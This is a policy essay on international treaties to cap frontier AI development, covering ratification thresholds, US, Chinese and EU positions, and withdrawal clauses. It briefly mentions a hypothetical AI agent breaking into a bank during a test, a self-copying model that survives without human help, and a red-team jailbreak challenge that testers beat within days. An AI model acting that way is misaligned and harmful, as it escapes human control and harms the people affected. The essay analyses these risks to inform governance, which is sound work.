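| A plain count | Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | In force after just over 3 years, without any nuclear power |
| A count and named states | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
| A count and a share of the activity | Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | In force after 15 months |
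| A count and a share of the activity | Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions | In force after 11 months |
| Every state on a list | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

If an agreement can't take effect until a few named states ratify it, those states are in from the start, but the list may leave out others that matter. The NPT took effect in 1970 without France and China, which already had nuclear weapons and didn't join until 1992.

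A rule based on a share of the activity is more flexible because several combinations of states can satisfy it, but it can still give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States, with 36 per cent, had refused to ratify, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia delayed ratification until late 2004 and in the meantime secured European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

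The test-ban treaty shows the danger of requiring every state on a list to ratify before an agreement takes effect. Its list consists of the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nine ratifications are still missing: those of the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt and Russia, which ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation has nonetheless built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agreement could likewise start its chip register and train its inspectors while waiting for the last ratifications.

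### A rule based on computing power

Advanced computing is the obvious activity to measure for frontier AI. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI computing clusters, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. These figures are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and large data centres have opened since.

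If those shares are right, the United States alone would meet the share required by either the Paris Agreement (55 per cent) or the Montreal Protocol (two thirds). If the treaty copied either threshold, it could take effect with the United States and nineteen countries that have no frontier developers, leaving China outside. No American president is likely to accept that.

The other countries have at most 85 per cent of the computing power without China, and at most 25 per cent without the United States. So a rule requiring twenty states with, say, 88 per cent could not be met without both countries, even if it named neither. It could be met without the European Union, whose share must be below 10 per cent. If negotiators think European membership is essential, the rule will have to name the European Union.

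Small errors in the data matter here. If China's true share were 10 per cent instead of 15, the rest of the world could reach 88 per cent without it. Governments would also have to agree whether a chip counts towards the country where it sits or the country whose company uses it. If chips were counted by location, the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres would count towards the host country. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced restrictions intended to stop such rentals, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

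The rule has to include the United States and China, so it would be simpler to name them than to set a share. A share would be more useful for deciding which other states to recruit. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have few AI developers but matter because they help make chips. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China would oppose its signing a treaty as one. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty would probably need a similar arrangement.

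### How one state can block a good agreement

The more states a treaty requires, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse. Bostrom and colleagues give a treaty that all signatories must ratify as an example of the spoiler case, in which any one party can block an action. They describe this as the unilateralist's curse "with merely the sign reversed".

Suppose twenty governments are considering an agreement that would truly benefit the world, with a value V* of +1. As in the earlier examples, each government's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and each ratifies if its estimate is positive. A government therefore ratifies with probability p = 84.1 per cent. The chance that all n required states ratify is

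pⁿ

For twenty states this is about 3 per cent, and for three named states about 60 per cent. If the treaty needs at least 15 of the twenty, whichever they are, the chance is the sum of the probabilities of exactly 15, 16 and so on up to 20:

Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 92 per cent

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from twenty. The same method gives the chance that a harmful agreement, with V* at −1, takes effect by mistake:

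| Ratifications needed | Good agreement takes effect | Harmful agreement takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any 5 of 20 | Almost always | 20% |
| Any 15 of 20 | 92% | Almost never |
| 3 named states | 60% | 0.4% |
| 3 named states and any 12 of the other 17 | 57% | Almost never |
| All 20 | 3% | Almost never |

If a treaty can't take effect until three particular states ratify it, also requiring ratification by any dozen others adds little risk that it will fail to take effect. Most of that risk comes from the named states, so there should be as few of them as possible. If 44 named states had to ratify, as in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the chance of the agreement taking effect would be about one in 2,000.

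These figures assume that governments want the common good, judge independently and decide only once. In practice, governments watch one another. The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement on the same day in September 2016, and within five weeks enough others had joined to meet the threshold for it to take effect. If all governments made the same error in judging an agreement, a good one would have an 84 per cent chance of taking effect under any of the rules. Governments can also change their minds after refusing, although the test-ban treaty suggests that this can take decades.

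The principle of conformity is a partial remedy. A government inclined to refuse should consider what it would mean if every other required state had ratified, because its refusal would make a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues' threshold for four agents can be reversed, so that each of four states would ratify unless its estimate of the agreement's value was below −1. The chance of a good agreement taking effect would then rise from 50 to 91 per cent, but the chance of a harmful one taking effect would also rise, from almost nothing to about 6 per cent.

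That advice won't persuade a government that refuses because the treaty is bad for its own country. For such a government, negotiators could make ratification conditional, so that neither the United States nor China would be bound by the limits until both had ratified.

### What states outside the agreement can do

Leaving a state out avoids its veto but also leaves it free to act. Suppose twenty states could each launch a harmful project with a value of −1. If all of them decide alone, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If seventeen join an agreement that forbids the project and three stay outside, the chance is

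1 − 0.841³ ≈ 40 per cent

It would be 29 per cent with two outsiders and 16 per cent with one. So an incomplete agreement can still remove much of the danger, but each state that is capable of the project and doesn't join increases the danger considerably.

The calculation assumes that every member obeys, that the outsiders also want the common good, and that they are no more optimistic about the project than the members. The last assumption is probably wrong, because a government that thinks the project is a good idea has a reason not to join. In the extreme case, the three outsiders are the three most optimistic of the twenty. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 97 per cent, the same as without the agreement, because in both cases the outcome depends on the most optimistic state.

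National advantage also raises the figure. In the earlier example of rivalry, if each of three states also expected a private gain of 1 from being first, the chance would be 87.5 per cent even if they were no more optimistic than the rest. The states that most need to join are therefore likely to be the hardest to recruit.

### The United States

The American government rejects international control of AI in principle, but it doesn't reject every rule. In his speech to Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said some bad elements needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). On the same day, Fox News reported Trump as saying that both he and Xi Jinping wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Frudd's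 *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to a global authority. He might accept some rules that he and Xi agreed between themselves. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, insists that the United States must stay ahead. Frudd reports that Bessent sees frontier American laboratories as the best defence against attacks using Chinese models. Washington would therefore probably sign only a treaty that covered Chinese open models, included strong checks and left the American lead more or less intact.

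The Senate would be another obstacle, because the president can't ratify a treaty until two thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it. Two years later the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by having both houses of Congress approve the agreement by an ordinary majority, as they do for most trade deals, or sometimes by acting alone, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement. An agreement that imposed new limits on private companies would almost certainly need legislation anyway, so approval by ordinary majority might suit it well. Some senators would object to bypassing the two-thirds vote.

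### The European Union

The European Union is the easiest of the three to imagine as a member. It has ratified one AI convention, twenty months after signing it, and the Commission's president signed the Call for Control. It already has a compute threshold in law and staff to supervise it. It would presumably want the treaty to fit the AI Act, so that companies did not have to satisfy two sets of tests. It would also want a real vote, which MIRI's draft would deny it.

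The EU process normally begins when ministers from the member states, meeting in the Council, authorise the Commission to negotiate. After signature, the European Parliament must consent and the Council takes the final decision. In most areas the Council needs only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population.

However, European law leaves national security to the member states, so a treaty that restricted military AI would probably need ratification by all 27 as well as by the Union. If each state had an 84 per cent chance of ratifying, as in the earlier example, the chance that all would ratify would be less than 1 per cent. That estimate is too pessimistic, because these governments negotiate together and are used to compromise, but a single holdout can still delay a treaty. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia,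 with about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the Union's trade agreement with Canada. That agreement also shows a way round the problem, since most of it took effect provisionally in 2017 while national parliaments were still considering it.

### China

China's public statements favour cooperation. Xi said in September that both China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The article describes Beijing as content with governance rhetoric "while conceding nothing on capability". That description seems fair so far, though nobody has yet made Beijing an offer that would test it.

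China would probably want better access to chips, or at least an end to new restrictions. It also objects to arrangements that exclude it. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, a Chinese spokesperson opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. An agreement that fixed the American lead in place would meet the same objection.

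In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology, help developing countries and coordinate rules, and the proposal did not include a limit on frontier models. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The Tribune reports that India has stayed out of WAICO because it distrusts China. WAICO could give China a ready group of supporters in treaty negotiations, many of whom would care more about access to AI than about stopping it.

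Ratification in China is formally simple. The State Council, the central government, submits the treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, and the president ratifies it once the committee approves. The committee is very unlikely to reject anything the Communist Party's leaders want. It approved the Paris Agreement on the same day that China deposited its ratification. But the leaders can also leave a signed treaty unratified. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it.

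### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An AI treaty could begin as a deal between the United States and China. The NPT began partly this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference, and other countries then negotiated changes. In November 2026, AI100, a Stanford University project on how AI affects society, concluded in its first overview in five years that rules to deal with AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. According to Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), AI100 was pessimistic about the leading countries keeping to any rules, since both treat AI as a competition they have to win.

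Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was hopeful about the meeting, while specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the newly announced channels would achieve much.

In September Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He raised the idea with Vice Premier He Lifeng during about eight hours of talks in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. Xi then spent three days in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September both governments confirmed they would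 set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but notes that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test and the company stopped it within an hour, officials could argue about whether they had to report it. An early warning might prevent Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would also reveal what the American model could do, so officials would be tempted to wait.

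Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese account called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. The two countries have agreed in principle to explore the notification mechanism, but its scope is still unclear. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously and that a human must always be involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of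 military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major action. The agreement also would not limit the training of any model, and Bessent presented it as separate from the competition over AI.

The United States has moved further with its partners. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure technology supply chains. According to VOA, the declaration covers sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks.

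The Pax Silica declaration does not address how capable a model may become. It could still help a later safety agreement, because governments that already work together against chip smuggling would find it easier to build a register of chips. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Call for Control, so they could link the two efforts. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, which matter most for chip production, have not signed the declaration. And the more Pax Silica looks like an alliance against China, the harder it will be to turn it into an agreement China would join.

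The Tribune's larger complaint is that the United States and China may write the rules for everyone else. It argues that India should help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before they do. A treaty that needs at least seventeen other ratifications would give countries like India some influence over the text, but only if they bargained together, because the two powers could replace any one of them with another.

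### What happened to the autonomous-weapons treaty

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, show what can happen when every state must agree on the text. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, but other reports support his main points.

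By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text still in dispute. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone understood. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about 2 a.m., the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the prohibitions were gone, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument, by consensus.

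The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts who draft the instrument will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. The United States and Russia had both opposed binding rules, but diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and thought the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

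This is only a partial example of the spoiler case, because Russia and the United States were probably protecting their own weapons programmes as well as judging what would be good for the world. Consensus gives a veto to a state with either motive. After two days of concessions, the majority got a text that both countries could accept, but it contained almost nothing that either had opposed.

Supporters of a treaty can leave such a forum. In 2008 a group of states agreed to ban cluster munitions through a treaty outside the UN weapons convention, and more than a hundred countries have since joined the ban. The United States, Russia and China have not, and in 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions. The ban still does some good, because each member that gives up these weapons puts fewer civilians at risk. Restraint by a hundred countries would protect people much less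 from dangerous AI, because a single non-member could release a system that harms everyone.

Moving a treaty to a forum without a veto doesn't help if the treaty's ratification rule restores the veto. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty at a disarmament conference that worked by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 specified states ratify it, and India, which is one of them, has blocked it by not ratifying.

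### Giving holdouts a reason to join

A state that stays outside an AI safety agreement gets much of the benefit without limiting its own AI development. If other countries' restraint makes a disaster less likely, the outsider is safer too. Members therefore need to make joining more attractive or penalize staying out.

The ozone agreements did both. From 1990 members stopped importing the restricted chemicals from countries outside the Montreal Protocol. The same year they set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, and those countries had ten extra years to comply. China and India, which had refused to join in 1987 because of the cost, joined in 1991 and 1992.

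Trade measures become more effective as membership grows. Suppose a country exports goods worth $100 billion a year and the members impose a 5 per cent tariff on outsiders. Staying out costs the country roughly $1 billion a year if members buy a fifth of its exports, and $4 billion if they buy four fifths. A country that expected to gain $2 billion a year from unrestricted AI would therefore stay out until membership had grown. Because the first members have the least leverage, this is another reason for the treaty not to bind anyone until enough large economies have ratified it. Tariffs would put little pressure on the United States, which could retaliate with its own.

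Access to chips is a natural reward for joining, because members would need to track chips anyway. It would appeal strongly to countries that import all their AI hardware, but it is uncertain how much China would concede for it. The best Nvidia chip China can currently buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, better chips would be very valuable to Beijing in the short run. But they would also reduce the lead Washington wants to keep, so the two governments would have to agree on where the chips went and what they could do.

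For most other countries, a share of the benefits may matter more. The treaty could guarantee members access to approved models, with a right to notice and an explanation before a supplier's government cut them off. After the American restrictions of June 2026, many governments would value that promise. The United States would give up a useful form of pressure, so it would want something in return, such as help with inspections and chip tracking.

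Generous rewards for joining bring more ratifications, but they make those ratifications weaker evidence that the agreement is a good one. In the earlier example, all three named states ratify a good agreement 60 per cent of the time. If each also expected a private loss of 1 from joining, the chance would fall to 12.5 per cent, and rewards worth 1 would bring it back to 60. But if the rewards exceeded the private loss by 2, each state would have an 84 per cent chance of ratifying even a harmful agreement, because the rewards would outweigh its doubts about the text.

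Rewards can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. If members offered the most to states with dangerous AI projects, other states might start projects so they could trade them for rewards. A more sensible rule would offer every member the same terms and pay extra only for costs that inspectors could check, such as moving chips to a monitored site.

The rewards also have to be unavailable to outsiders. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy in return for giving up the bomb. India never joined, and it tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. Yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at American urging, exempted it from their rule against selling to countries like it. The suppliers had strategic and commercial reasons, but other governments could see that India had lost less by staying out than they expected. Chip sellers would also be tempted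 to make exceptions for outsiders, and a country that joined to get chips could later leave and keep using them for years.

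## How long the agreement lasts and how states leave it

A country that leaves with its chips can resume training within hours, so an agreement's exit rules affect how much protection the agreement gives. If the limits end too soon, states could start racing again with more chips than they had when the agreement began. If the limits never end, people may lose the benefits of AI that has become safe to build, and governments that see no way out may refuse to join or may cheat.

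If a treaty doesn't mention leaving, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end it by common consent. A single state can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich suggests this might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than its members. But people are already discussing that possibility, so other members could reply that the parties had foreseen it. It would be safer to write the exit rules into the treaty.

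### When to lift the limits

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, and that a few outsiders could still develop frontier AI, though less well. Members would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions, which would depend on the dangers the agreement was meant to reduce:

- **Misuse, such as engineered pandemics.** Members might require a capable model that produces nothing harmful even when well-paid testers attack it.
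- **Loss of control.** They might require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or a mathematical proof that it meets safety requirements.
- **Job losses and international tension.** Each government might have to publish a plan for coping with advanced AI at home and for how it would act abroad.
- **Racing between companies.** Members might wait until a single global project had replaced the competing ones.

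A misuse test can be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic had testers spend about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Members would therefore need long public tests before raising the cap. Finke doesn't think any of these conditions would be enough on its own.

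Members could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But a period without serious incidents under a cap is weak evidence that development without the cap would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.

Finke grades each way of ending the limits on four criteria: accuracy (how well it shows that the danger has gone), verifiability (how easily members can tell that the condition holds), how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

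| How the limits end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
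| Members set the conditions later | – | – | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement. He considers accuracy the most important criterion, which favours waiting for progress on safety, but nobody yet knows how to define enough progress. He therefore recommends imposing the limits immediately and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

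### What happens on the last day

A known end date gives developers time to prepare. A country with 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If its stock of chips doubled every year, it would have 3.2 million H100s after five years and could finish the same run in four or five days.

Under Finke's main proposal, an extension needs every member's consent, so the government most optimistic about AI can end the limits, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that lifting the limits would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that governments make the same independent errors as in the earlier examples. If only the United States and China had to consent, there would be a 29 per cent chance that at least one refused. If NATO's 32 members and China all had to consent, the chance would be more than 99 per cent. Finke suggests that a chosen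 group of members could decide instead, which would help if the group were small or voted by majority.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its limits continue until the Executive Council changes them by consensus. A conference of all members would review the treaty every three years but couldn't lift the limits itself. If lifting the limits had become a good idea, with a value of +1, the United States and China would both agree to it 71 per cent of the time, while all 33 governments would agree less than 1 per cent of the time.

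An indefinite term is safer if ending the limits too early could be catastrophic, and a fixed term is better if the main danger is an unnecessary ban that nobody can remove. A treaty could instead end automatically when a safety condition is met, though none of the treaties Finke surveyed ends that way. Somebody would still have to decide whether the condition had been met, so this design might not avoid either problem.

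### How earlier treaties ended

Older arms treaties combined a term with a right to leave:

| Treaty | Term | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | 3 months | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
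| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. When President George W. Bush gave notice, he said the treaty stopped the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Russia objected, but the clause left the judgement to the country that wanted to leave. The two countries used the notice period to finish a short treaty that cut nuclear warheads but had no inspections of its own. An AI treaty with the same withdrawal clause would let a government leave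 because it was worried about a rival's progress.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The notice period allowed time for talks with the United States, and North Korea suspended its notice in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003, about two weeks after expelling the inspectors, it said it would leave the next day because it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. This left almost no time to negotiate. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal, but their objection didn't stop the nuclear test of 2006.

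New START expired without either country withdrawing. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), and they had already used the permitted extension in 2021. Russia had stopped allowing inspections, but the United States never accused it of exceeding the numerical limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but a Putin adviser said the US government never officially replied.

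Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months ended, Kommersant reported that the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject. On 19 November 2026, the leaders of all three countries agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

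A fixed-term AI agreement could end the same way. Its limits might expire while they were still working, because one member held out for better terms or wanted another country to join. Drafters could reduce this danger with a clause that keeps the limits in force for another year or two while members negotiate, unless a large majority votes to end them.

### One departure, step by step

Suppose a member state with 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres still has its engineers and wants to train a model with as much compute as Grok 4. If it gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January 2030, it could lawfully start training on 1 May under Finke's four-month rule and finish in late September. Under the twelve-month rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it couldn't start until January 2031 and, if it kept its chips, would finish in late May.

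During the notice period, on-site inspectors should notice if a run that large began early, but they could do little about most of the preparation. The government could order more chips, hire researchers, collect data and plan the run. Meanwhile, other members could negotiate, prepare sanctions or get their own projects ready.

Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. He worries that an outsider could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and that members would then need to leave quickly to stay ahead. If no outsider could do this, he would omit the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves, so they want a longer delay. A treaty could address both concerns by keeping the twelve-month delay but letting members jointly raise the cap in an emergency, so that they could respond to an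 outsider without anyone leaving.

When a state leaves the treaty, its duty to admit inspectors normally ends. The treaty could require inspections to continue, but the government could still keep inspectors out, as North Korea did. The other members could then use satellites and other intelligence to detect that its data centres were busy, but perhaps not to find out what they were computing.

The remaining members might want a right to suspend their own obligations. The Vienna Convention allows this in some cases after a serious breach, but a lawful withdrawal isn't a breach, so the treaty would need its own clause. If members could suspend as soon as they received notice, they could start training in January while the departing country was still bound until May. Immediate suspension would make leaving less attractive, but one announcement could restart the race within days. It would be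 better to let members suspend only when the withdrawal takes effect, or earlier if inspectors catch the departing country training.

Scher and colleagues go much further in their draft, which requires a departing country to spend its year of notice handing over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or making them permanently unusable. They say they found little precedent for this. If the country complied, it couldn't start the training run in 2031. A government leaving in order to train would probably refuse, which would put it in breach and expose it to sanctions or the attacks that the draft permits.

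The clause may therefore be most useful as an early warning, because a country that hadn't begun to give up its chips by the spring would be showing what it intended. The article on withdrawal sets no deadlines within the year, so drafters would need to add some. They would also have to persuade the United States and China to sign a treaty under which leaving meant giving up most of their AI industry.

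Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures against withdrawal that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips, or members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Either measure would slow a departure more than a notice period could, but a government might also use the switches as a weapon in an unrelated dispute.

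### What governments could lose by waiting

Governments can negotiate these clauses only if limits are still possible when they decide they want them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make limits impossible before then. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so he assumes a similar system of limits.

He lists fifteen developments and rates how easily anyone could undo them. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks and society's growing dependence on AI. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse:

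- steady improvements in training methods
- new approaches to AI that need much less training compute
- the creation of a model that is catastrophically dangerous or could help build one
- the release or theft of such a model
- the release of a dangerous model that can copy itself and survive without human help

Once a developer creates a dangerous model, even privately, governments would have to supervise small groups of chips. Training the model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer could offer to delete it, but couldn't prove to other governments that no copy remained, because model weights are easy to copy and training normally leaves many copies on different machines.

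Barnett gives no date for when it will be too late. He infers that the window is closing from three trends: smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more places, researchers keep publishing ways to train across many sites, and companies are trying to automate AI research. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act early. The trends make it plausible that the window is closing, but they can't show whether governments have one year left or ten.

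He recommends five steps that governments could take without a treaty:

- **Track existing chips.** Governments would find stockpiles, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. They would also encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- **Keep chip production concentrated.** Export controls would keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections.
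- **Develop monitoring tools.** Governments would fund methods to distinguish training from running a model, and make them strong enough to resist another state's attempts to cheat.
- **Follow what models can do.** Developers would report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
- **Talk to rivals.** The United States and China could exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their progress.

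The last step has barely begun. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to an AI dialogue and incident channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The measures include no verification or enforcement.

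Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today, which is probably true compared with a ban. But they mostly protect governments' ability to control hardware, while all five of the developments he considers almost irreversible concern research or models. Better reporting might warn officials that a company was close to building a dangerous model, but nothing on the list would stop the company, so governments could follow all his advice and still lose the option he wants to preserve.

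### The danger of fixing early mistakes in place

McBride and Thierer's objection that it is too early to settle the rules also applies to preparations. Treaties are hard to correct. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the NPT or the Outer Space Treaty. Scher and colleagues made their own draft treaty hard to amend, partly because overzealous officials might otherwise add restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. But this would also make any misguided restriction in the original text hard to remove.

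National measures are easier to repeal, though some would have lasting effects. A location tracker built into a chip stays for the chip's lifetime. Steering small buyers towards rented computing would strengthen the large cloud companies, which might then lobby to keep the rule. Some of these companies also develop frontier AI, and Barnett lists the political influence of AI companies as a threat to future limits. The effort could also prove misdirected if a new kind of AI needed few specialised chips.

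His argument depends on an imbalance between two mistakes. If governments prepare and never need the limits, they waste money and put up with some bad rules. If they wait too long, they may be unable to impose limits at all. Let n be the chance that governments will need limits, w the chance that waiting would make them impossible, and H the harm the limits would prevent. Preparing is worth its cost, c, if

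c < n × w × H

If n is 10 per cent and w is 20 per cent, preparation is worthwhile as long as its cost, c, is less than 2 per cent of the harm. If the harm were a global catastrophe, that would justify a lot of spending on chip registers and monitoring research. But nobody has measured n or w, and c should include the cost of rules that stay in force after they're needed. An immediate ban is harder to justify this way, because its cost would include all the useful AI that companies couldn't build in the meantime.

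The inequality also assumes that the five preparatory steps work. If they preserved the option in only half the cases where waiting would have lost it, they would be worth half as much.

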